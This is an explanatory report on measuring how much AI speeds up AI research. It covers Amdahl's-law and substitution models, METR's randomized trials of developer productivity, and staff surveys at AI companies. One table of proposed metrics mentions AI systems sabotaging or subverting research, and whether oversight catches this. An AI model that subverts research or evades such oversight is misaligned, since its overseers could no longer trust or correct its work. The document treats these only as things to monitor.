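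The three researchers also rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of the work. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction, at 4 it completes most of the task from a general request, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. The ratings are their own judgments, which they call quite subjective. Owen reports that in earlier waves of automation, ratings of this kind explained only perhaps 1% to 10% of later changes in hiring and wages.

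Even with perfect ratings, a forecaster could not calculate how much AI would speed up research, because the list does not include how long each task takes. If AI fully automated half of the sixty tasks but those tasks filled only a tenth of researchers' time, research would go about 11% faster. The list is more useful for interpreting other evidence. When a benchmark score rises, the list can help a forecaster see which parts of the job the benchmark covers. Some tasks may also disappear without anyone automating them. For example, AI systems that share information directly might not need to write memos for one another.

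### How AI researchers divide their time

No published study appears to measure how researchers at the leading AI companies spend their working hours. All eight of Owen's interviewees said engineering and debugging can be time-consuming, but they gave only rough impressions of the hours involved. One estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails to work. The more senior participants spent less time on engineering because they had moved into managing other people. Owen suggested measuring researchers' time properly, for example by recording their screens.

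In a survey between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, how they divided their working time. METR did not have the capacity to analyze those answers, but its data checks suggest that people find the question hard. By far the most common flaw was that someone's answers, even on the lowest reading, added up to at least 150% of their working hours.

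*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) breaks down the time a researcher spent on one project, which used AI agents to write and evaluate multiple-choice exam questions. The project took about 80 hours over ten days. Building and operating the software pipeline took 52.5% of that time, and defining the research problem took 10%. The agents wrote all the questions. This was a small project outside the leading AI companies, and the researcher was already using AI, so the breakdown is weak evidence of how the same work would have been done without AI.

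AI agents leave more complete records than people do. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) includes activity logs of agents that prepared data, trained models and tested the results. In six runs on a mathematics benchmark, waiting and grading took between 76% and 91% of the elapsed time. Across all the benchmarks, the share ranged from 35% to 95%.

Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, surveyed 484 software developers at Microsoft in June and July 2024. Communication and meetings took about 12% of their week, coding 11%, debugging 9%, designing new systems 6% and reviewing code 5%. The developers estimated their own hours, only 8% of those invited completed the survey, and a company-wide security push may have displaced some of their usual work. AI researchers may well spend more time on code than these developers, but the figures are a reason not to assume that people who write software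 for a living spend most of their time writing it.

### Why faster coding has a limited effect

Suppose that tasks which AI speeds up used to take a share p of a researcher's time, and that AI makes them s times as fast. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the unaffected tasks still take 1−p, and the others now take p/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the overall speed-up:

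speed-up = 1 / ((1−p) + p/s)

If coding takes up half of a job's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the job takes 0.5 + 0.0625, or 0.5625, of the original time, a speed-up of 1.78 times. If coding took no time at all, the other half of the job would remain and the speed-up would be 2 times. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if AI helps with tasks that used to take at least 90% of the time.

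Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after a similar limit on how much extra processors can speed up a program. Anthropic considers its bottleneck in human code review an example.

The limit depends heavily on p. For Microsoft's developers, coding and debugging together took about a fifth of the week, so doing both instantly would make them only 1.25 times as fast. If half of an AI researcher's time goes to coding and 70% of that is debugging, AI that fixed every bug instantly would give a speed-up of about 1.5. In the mathematics runs from *VibeTraining-Bench*, an agent that did everything instantly except waiting and grading would finish 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. Better agents might instead need fewer or shorter training runs, which the formula does not account for.

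### When the mix of work changes

The formula describes how much sooner someone would finish a fixed list of tasks, but people change their lists. In one METR study, some developers reported that once they had AI agents, they attempted different types of tasks that suited the agents' strengths. Time saved on the new tasks then overstates the gain, because some of them would not have been worth the time without AI. Anthropic gives the example of over 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Since nobody would have spent four years on them, Anthropic did not gain four years of useful work.

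The same problem affects estimates based on records of finished work. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and used language models to estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed included work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates only as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. METR analyzed the coding sessions of seven of its own staff and found that AI sped up the assisted tasks by a factor of about 1.5 to 13, but it considers the true productivity gain substantially lower.

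Changes in the mix of tasks can also make the formula underestimate the speedup. When code takes little effort to write, a researcher may be able to run a valuable kind of experiment for the first time. A comparison based on the old tasks would miss that gain. Automation also creates new work, such as instructing agents and checking what they produce.

Time shares become out of date as AI speeds up tasks. The formula uses the share from before AI, but a survey conducted today measures the share with AI. In the example above, coding takes only 11% of the researcher's time after it becomes eight times as fast, and putting that share into the formula would give a speed-up of 1.11 instead of 1.78. If q is today's share, the same work without AI would take (1−q) + q×s times as long, which gives 1.78 again. This correction works only if people would have done the same tasks without AI, and they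 often would not have.

### Essential tasks in the growth model

Economists account for changes in the mix of work with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, models an economy that produces its output from many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. The elasticity between tasks is less than one, so even a great deal of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. The three economists call this a "weak link" model because the tasks that improve least limit total output.

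"Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" explains why automation may leave growth steady. As machines get cheaper, automated tasks take up a smaller share of spending, and the essential tasks people still do take up a larger share. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. In one example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Almost all tasks are eventually automated, yet growth settles at a constant rate and workers still receive about two thirds of all income. Aghion and colleagues argue that the same effect can prevent explosive growth when AI automates the production of ideas.

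Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies a simple version of this kind of model to research, with only two kinds of work: coding and everything else. If people divide their time so as to produce the most research, the overall gain is:

gain = [(1−p) + p × s^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work. When σ is zero, researchers need the two kinds in fixed proportions, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. When σ is one, it becomes s^p. The table gives the results for someone who originally spent half their time coding.

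| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain if coding is 8 times as fast | Gain if coding is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.83 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.5 | No limit |

So the limit of 2 applies only if extra code is worthless without a matching amount of other work, but there is some limit whenever the elasticity is below one. Once AI is very fast at the tasks it can do, making it faster still adds little, so the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research weakens unless AI also takes over more tasks. Charles Jones concludes that faster economic growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links. Yet each newly automated task can bring a lasting benefit. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that on individual tasks in the United States, machine productivity has historically grown at least three percentage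 points a year faster than worker productivity.

### From eight times the code to twice the research

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its engineers on average merged eight times as much code per day as they did before coding agents. It describes the baseline variously as 2024, 2021–2024 and 2021–2025. The first two hardly differ, because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", and outsiders do not know how much faster its staff write code.

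In July 2026, Kwa argued that this figure nevertheless implies an uplift of more than 2 for Anthropic's researchers from coding agents alone. An uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as making every researcher twice as fast at everything. The argument assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, that coding used to take up half of researchers' time, that AI helps only with coding, and that researchers divide their time in the way that most benefits research.

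Under these assumptions, researchers cannot need code and other work in fixed proportions, because even infinitely fast coding would then only double the amount of both, but Anthropic's code output has risen eightfold. If the elasticity is one, researchers keep spending half their time on code, so coding must have become eight times as fast. The uplift is then the square root of 8, or 2.83. Kwa also works out what an eightfold increase would require at other elasticities.

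| Elasticity of substitution | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with the elasticity because two effects offset each other. If other work is hard to replace, researchers move time out of coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast. If code easily replaces other work, they move time into coding, and part of the extra code comes from the added time. The near-perfect balance is partly luck, since it occurs when output rises about 7.4-fold. A rise of 3-fold or 30-fold would have made the uplift depend much more on the elasticity.

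The result depends more on the assumed share of researchers' time that coding used to take, which nobody has measured. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked, and acknowledges substantial uncertainty about it. With an elasticity of one, the uplift exceeds 2 only if the share was more than a third. If it was one fifth, the share that Microsoft's developers spent on coding and debugging, the uplift would be about 1.5. The calculation therefore relies on an informal poll as well as company data.

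Kwa also examines the assumption that all code is equally valuable. If AI speeds up important code much less than routine code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when allowed to use AI. Dividing Anthropic's figure by 1.83, a rough central estimate from that trial, leaves a 4.4-fold increase in code and an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the rise, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and output then rose to 8 times the baseline in mid-2026.

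Some of the new code may hardly matter. Kwa describes METR staff building a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and redoing a whole statistical analysis for a single check. People may also spend more time producing code than is good for their research because doing so has become more fun. Someone who is confident that research needs code and other work in nearly fixed proportions could reverse Kwa's argument and conclude from the eightfold rise that much of the new code has little value.

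Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one number. Rush estimates that the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of what remains has very little value. With half the time spent on coding, that gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also worries more than Kwa about whose code is counted. Anthropic divides by everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so some of the increase may have come from people who do not do research. The figure is also an average, so a few people running many agents could raise it without much change for the typical researcher.

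Kwa still considers an uplift of about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, but notes that it could be higher because AI probably helps with work other than coding too. If AI made that other work 1.3 times as fast, an uplift of 2.83 would rise to 3.22. These estimates are consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of two, because overall progress also depends on computing power. By one rough formula that Kwa cites, a researcher uplift of 2.83 speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.77.

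### What companies could measure

Data on how Anthropic's researchers now spend their time would help settle this dispute. By Kwa's table, if they still spend about half their time on code, the elasticity is probably close to one, and if they spend much less, other work is probably limiting their output. Chan, Padarath and colleagues include researchers' time among 14 metrics they would like companies and outside organizations to track.

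| Source of data | Proposed metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behavior; the yearly fall in computing power needed for a given performance |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers divide their time; defects in AI's work; attempts by AI to subvert research |
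| Company records | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how computing power is divided among activities; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without human approval |

To measure time use, they propose software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. It would separate traditional research, such as designing experiments, from work that AI has created, such as instructing agents and reviewing their output. This would avoid the impossible totals in METR's survey, but someone still has to build the software and address employees' privacy concerns. It would also miss the time people spend thinking away from their computers. A shift in how researchers spend their hours might reflect a change in company priorities instead of automation.

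Several of the other metrics are ambiguous on their own, which is why Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend combining them. A company that automates a lot of research may need fewer people, but it may also hire more if their judgment becomes the bottleneck. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also suggest that a rise in computing power's share of the research budget could be a sign of automation. In the weak-link model, automating more tasks raises that share but cheaper computing lowers it, so a company could automate much of its research while the share stays the same.

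## Trials that compared developers' beliefs with measured speed

Kwa inferred the uplift of Anthropic's researchers from the amount of code they merge, and had to assume how they used to divide their time. A randomized trial needs fewer assumptions because it randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI. With enough tasks, those done with AI should be about as hard as those done without it, so a difference in working time is probably due to AI. Such a trial measures speed uplift, or how much faster a given set of tasks gets done with AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that these trials increasingly inform decisions about deploying and governing AI.

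Early trials often used small exercises. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, and those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, took 56% less time. But few developers spend most of their working time on such exercises, and AI models' training data probably includes many similar programs.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

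METR ran its trial on work that developers wanted to do anyway. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour. Their projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years.

The developers listed bugs to fix and features to add, splitting up jobs of more than two hours where they could, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes that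 reviewers requested. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not appear more productive by splitting the AI-assisted work into more pieces.

The 136 tasks with AI took 34% longer on average than the 110 without it. Some of this difference was chance, since the developers' forecasts suggest that the tasks with AI were slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for difficulty with this equation:

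log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

The variable AI is 1 for tasks that allowed AI use and 0 for the others. The last term accounts for difficulty, so β measures the effect of allowing AI, and e^β − 1 is the percentage change in time. Allowing AI increased the time by an estimated 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI allowed |
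|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measurement | +19% |

The outside experts had read a detailed description of the study, and METR offered them money for accurate forecasts. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at leading AI companies. The developers had a chance to learn from experience, but their estimate changed by only four percentage points.

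### Why the gap matters for surveys

The developers' final estimate was 39 percentage points from the measured result. They thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but it made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the bottom of the confidence interval, their estimate was off by 22 points. The measured ratio of 0.84 is an "uplift" below one, a term that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids because it implies an improvement.

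Surveys of uplift rely on people's sense of how they would have done without AI. METR's developers were unusually well placed to judge this, because they had just completed almost half of their tasks without AI and had written down how long each task took. They were still wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. A researcher who uses AI all day has no such comparison. Outside experts' estimates were even further off than the developers'. METR's own staff, who presumably had this result in mind, gave lower estimates than any other group in METR's 2026 survey.

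The trial's result cannot be used to correct answers in other surveys, because one trial cannot show whether the error grows in proportion to the true effect, stays constant or shrinks. If people always overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5, someone who reported working twice as fast would really be about 1.3 times as fast, but this calculation assumes that the error is proportional.

The developers were much better at comparing tasks with one another. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. AI didn't slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected it to help most, and the less help they expected, the more it slowed them down. Surveys may therefore help identify which research tasks AI helps with most, even if the average uplift they report is much too high.

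### Possible causes of the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear or no evidence for the other ten. They caution that the evidence on each is only suggestive, because it often comes from small subsets of the tasks.

Three of the five explanations concern the projects. The developers knew the code so well that AI could add little to what they knew, the projects were large and complex, and much of the relevant knowledge was unwritten. For example, a developer might know that an odd-looking line keeps old data usable, but this isn't written anywhere the AI could read it.

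Another explanation is that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. In the screen recordings that METR labeled, developers working on AI-assisted tasks spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and another 4% waiting for it.

The fifth explanation is that developers were too optimistic about how much AI helped them. They could have ignored the AI whenever it slowed them down, and presumably would have if they had noticed. Some said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Developers who found the work easier may have thought it was also faster, although others noticed no difference in effort.

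Becker and colleagues ruled out some of the less interesting explanations for their result. They found AI use in only 3 of 54 recordings of tasks that developers were supposed to do without AI. Most developers used models that were among the best available at the time. Using the length of the recordings instead of the reported times barely changed the result.

### Objections to the trial

The trial had only sixteen developers, but each worked both with and without AI, so differences in speed between developers affected both sides of the comparison. Three quarters of them were slower with AI. Most methods of accounting for similarities among one developer's tasks gave about the same confidence interval as the original, but one gave a somewhat wider interval, and the original was already close to including zero. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect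 on their speed than that AI slowed them down.

Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the developers were unusually familiar with their projects. They found a larger slowdown on the kinds of tasks developers knew best, and say that AI might substantially speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. Researchers at an AI company also work in large codebases they know well, but they presumably write more short-lived code for experiments than maintainers of a mature project do.

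Critics have also pointed to the developers' lack of practice with Cursor, which only 44% had used before. However, AI slowed those who had used it about as much as the others, and excluding each person's first eight AI-assisted tasks made little difference. The one developer who initially reported more than 50 hours of experience was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer reported having had over 100 hours before the study, and was slower with AI. Together, the two showed roughly no effect, which is weak evidence about the value of long practice.

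At least 40 of the 246 tasks came from machine-learning libraries, including a library for training large language models. Maintaining these libraries is similar to the engineering that AI researchers do. But the trial did not cover choosing experiments, waiting for training runs or interpreting results, so it cannot show how AI affected research as a whole.

### The late-2025 round

METR began a second round in August 2025, when developers were increasingly using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can carry out longer tasks with less supervision. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. METR now paid $50 an hour. It published the estimates in February 2026, in a notice titled *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

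| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Speed uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both later estimates suggest a speed-up, but both are also consistent with no effect. METR does not trust them as measures of AI's current effect, mainly because of which developers took part and which tasks they submitted.

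More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI, so the people who expected the most from AI were the most likely to be missing. One participant said "my head's going to explode" after too much work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them that way.

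Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the rest. AI would save 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI helps with, the measured saving on the remaining seven is 14%. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the hardest ones, work without AI would look faster than it really was.

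METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made these problems worse, because developers got less in return for giving up a favorite tool. The two rounds are also hard to compare, because the pay changed, most of the developers were new, and the tools were improving.

Running several agents at once also makes it harder to measure how long each task takes. Suppose a developer normally needs two hours per task but finishes two tasks in three hours by running two agents at the same time. If the developer reports three hours for each task, AI appears to have made the tasks take 50% longer, when it reduced the total time from four hours to three. Participants told METR that they often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

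METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the newer models as causing "material acceleration". The slowdown measured in early 2025 does not apply to current tools.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates an overall speedup of 6%, with effects of 5% to 25% depending on the context. Under deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and developers, the estimate rises to about 20%. But reweighting the data cannot reveal whether AI has a much larger effect on the missing work than on anything in the data.

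METR has considered several other designs. Developers might accept a ban on AI more readily during a short, better-paid experiment. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks, but would make the experiment less realistic. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. But even more people might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

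### Experiments from 2026

No published trial appears to have randomized access to AI among researchers at a leading AI company. The closest is a small experiment in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), in which five people tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences by running the original code on the original data. Each person worked on ten papers, five with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and five without it, for 50 sessions in all. At least one person attempted each paper with the agent, and at least one attempted it without.

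Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 unaided sessions reached the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the assisted sessions, the agent did everything after the initial setup, so a researcher could have spent much of that time on other work. Counting only the hours a person had to be present might have shown a larger gain.

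All five participants co-wrote the study, and they had no independently verified results to check their answers against, so the experiment cannot show whether the faster work was equally accurate. Reproducing a known result is only one part of research. If it takes up a tenth of a researcher's time, doing it 2.11 times as fast speeds up their work overall by only about 6%.

The largest of the 2026 studies, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), examined Microsoft engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the second week of January 2026. The engineers had chosen to use these agents, so the study was not a randomized trial. The researchers used 15 months of earlier data to model how the adopters' output usually moved with that of engineers who never used the agents, then predicted what the adopters would have produced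 without the agents.

Over the next four months, adopters merged 24% more pull requests (packages of proposed code changes) than predicted, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain showed no clear sign of fading. The researchers also ran the same analysis as if the agents had arrived in October 2025 and found essentially no effect. This makes a flaw in the method less likely, but it does not rule out some other change in January that affected mainly the adopters. Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

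The 24% is not directly comparable with METR's figures. Engineers with agents may split their work into smaller pull requests or take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. METR avoided the splitting problem by fixing the tasks in advance. Microsoft's engineers already had other AI coding tools, so the study measured only what command-line agents added, which may be much less than the total effect of AI.

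Working faster with AI can also leave developers with a poorer understanding of their code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 54 computer-science students to build a small web game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. When all the students then extended their games without the agent, those who had used it did only slightly better overall, and they did worse than chatbot users whose first versions were equally good.

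The agent in this study ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, so its speed advantage is out of date. The loss of understanding could persist with better models, because it comes from developers not writing the code themselves. Two of Owen's interviewees had warned that researchers may need to study AI-written code closely before they can form their next hypothesis. If so, a trial that measures only the time until the code works will overstate how much time AI saves in research.

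The 2026 results range from 24% more pull requests to work done more than twice as fast, and much of the difference may come from what each study measured. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, finds that the evidence on productivity is hard to interpret and the results are hard to compare.

### Do people still misjudge the effect?

Current tools are much more useful than those of early 2025, but people may not have become better at judging them. Returning developers in METR's second round took 18% less time on tasks with AI. A developer who believed throughout 2025 that AI saved them 20% of their time would have been badly wrong early in the year and nearly right by the end, without having learned anything about their own productivity.

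In some ways it has become harder for developers to judge how much AI speeds them up. Those who no longer work without AI have only old memories to compare with, and those who run several agents at once may not know how long any one task took. But a large enough speedup is easy to notice. One developer told METR about avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Even if that estimate were off by a factor of 1.5, the speedup would still be very large. However, nobody measured the 20 hours, and developers' estimates in early 2025 were badly wrong.

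METR thinks its estimates from the second round are too low because developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Withholding those tasks would lower the estimates only if the developers' expectations were at least roughly right. The first trial supports this assumption, since developers could tell which tasks AI would help with more, even though they misjudged the average effect.

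The February notice does not report the gap between developers' beliefs and the measured times in the second round. Even if it did, the gap would be hard to interpret. If a developer believed that AI doubled their speed and the trial found a time saving of 18%, they might have overestimated the effect, or they might have kept the tasks where AI helped most out of the trial. The early-2025 gap is a good reason to distrust the size of self-reported gains, but nobody knows how large the error is with current tools, or even whether people still overestimate the effect.

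## Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them

Asking people how much AI helps them is much cheaper than running a randomized trial. A company can survey its staff in a few days and ask about parts of research that nobody knows how to time. The developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged AI's effect, but surveys are still almost the only public evidence on how useful the newest models are inside AI companies. It therefore matters what respondents thought they were estimating.

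### What METR asked

METR ran one of the more detailed of these surveys between February and April 2026. It found the 349 respondents through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their contacts. Besides researchers and academics, they included 87 software engineers and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years but had used AI agents for only seven months. METR paid about 70% of them an average of $200. Even so, only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, compared with 15% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, so people with unusual views about AI may be overrepresented.

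One question was about speed, meaning how much longer respondents' tasks would have taken without AI. Three others were about value, which METR defined as whatever the respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable:

- how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many people with the same skills and knowledge, but no AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement
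- what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI

The median answer for speed was 3, meaning the tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. The medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on the question.

Some of that range is hard to explain. Someone who, without AI, would have needed two months to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced half the value without it, but the answers to the two questions differed noticeably. METR had also expected the question about replacements to produce the highest numbers, because people lose time coordinating with one another, but it did not clearly do so.

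For one of the value questions, METR also asked about past and future uplift. The median respondent estimated an uplift of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. Respondents therefore expected uplift to grow more slowly in the coming year (25%) than in the previous one (54%).

The estimate for March 2025 in METR's survey roughly matches what developers in METR's trial wrongly believed at about that time. The survey covers different people doing different work, so its respondents were not necessarily equally wrong. But agreement with earlier self-estimates does not make the survey's estimate more accurate.

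### Why speed overstates value

People take on different tasks once AI makes some of them quick. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to make a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Suppose the website takes four hours of a 40-hour week, and AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours. Without AI, the website would have taken 120 hours and the whole week's work would have taken 156 hours, so the correct answer to the speed question is 156/40, or 3.9.

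But no academic would have spent three weeks on that website. If it is worth six hours of ordinary work, the value of the week has risen from 40 to 42 hours of ordinary work, an uplift of 1.05. The academic could truthfully report working almost four times as fast while producing only 5% more value.

In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) calls such work a "Cadillac task", something a person does only because AI has made it quick. METR distinguishes three measures of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the work people would have done without it. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their current work would take without AI. Uplift in value usually lies between the two.

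METR illustrates this with a software engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then doubles the speed of writing pull requests, so the engineer, still dividing the day equally, finishes four documents and eight pull requests. The old tasks would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. The new tasks would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5. METR assumes that value equals the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. Value then rises from 4 to about 5.66, an uplift of 1.41.

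In a second version, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, and the three measures differ much more.

| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Uplift in value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Uplift on new tasks | 1.5 | 3 |

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves that the measures come in this order under certain conditions. The lower limit holds because someone with AI can do the old tasks faster and use the time saved to do more of them. The upper limit holds because someone without AI could match today's value by doing today's tasks by hand. There may be a quicker way to produce the same value, so the extra value could be worth at most the time those tasks would take. Economists use the same argument to put limits on the true change in the cost of living, since shoppers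 buy different things when prices change.

The proof assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, and that people divide their time in the most valuable way. To do that, they must know which tasks AI speeds up. METR notes that the order can reverse if they are badly wrong about this.

Uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by any amount. For example, a co-author of the proof started building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. Earlier tools had already greatly reduced the work of building an app, but not enough for this person to bother, which is evidence that the apps were worth little compared with the months of work they would once have taken. Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that such tasks partly explain why workers report being 2 to 10 times as productive while economy-wide productivity grows only modestly.

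In METR's survey, the median estimate was 3 for speed and at most 2 for value. The speed estimate was higher, as expected, but METR was surprised that the gap was not larger. It has the impression that people commonly think in terms of speed. If some respondents did so even when asked about value, the value estimates are too high as well.

### Checks on the answers

METR gave respondents points for each contradiction in their answers. For example, they received three points if they reported more experience with AI agents than with AI programming tools in general, or if they said that AI sped them up but made their work less valuable. METR removed the 10 people with the most points from the original 359. About a third of respondents had no contradictions, and the answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated. A stricter or looser cutoff would have changed few of the main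 results, although the median for speed was sensitive to it.

These checks can catch careless answers but not a mistake that someone makes consistently. A person who wrongly believes that AI doubles the value of their work can answer all three value questions without contradicting themselves.

METR also tried to check whether people would back their estimates with money. The median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month. If people earned exactly what they produced, this would match an uplift of 1.4, since losing AI would cut their output by 29%. An uplift of 2 would imply giving up half. But most of the benefit goes to employers, so employees have little reason to pay for it themselves. METR also didn't know respondents' salaries, so it had Claude estimate them from employer and location. Some people offered more than their entire estimated salary, and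 METR considers the evidence weak.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that knowing the trial's result made their answers more accurate. That knowledge could also have made them too cautious, or AI may actually help them less because their work is different or they have fewer chances to switch to tasks that suit AI.

At the other extreme, seven respondents gave answers of at least 10 to two or more of the value questions. METR examined each case:

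- Two had published work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.
- Two made claims about AI agents that did not match METR's sense of what agents could do.
- One did seem to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this showed greater speed or quantity more than greater value.
- Two gave too little information to judge.

METR therefore could not confirm a tenfold gain in value in any of the seven cases. It acknowledges that its own bias could easily have affected this review, and a gain may not be visible in public work. The check is still useful because it compares people's answers with something other than their own opinions.

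### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic has surveyed its employees several times, with different questions and very different numbers of people.

| Survey | Respondents | Reported gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 staff survey | 132 | 1.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 16 | Median 2 times, range 1.3 to 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 | About 4 times |

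In the 2025 survey, employees said they used Claude for 60% of their work. Anthropic found that they spent only slightly less time on each kind of task but produced considerably more. Employees also said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. Some of that work may have been very valuable, but it is also where one would expect to find Cadillac tasks.

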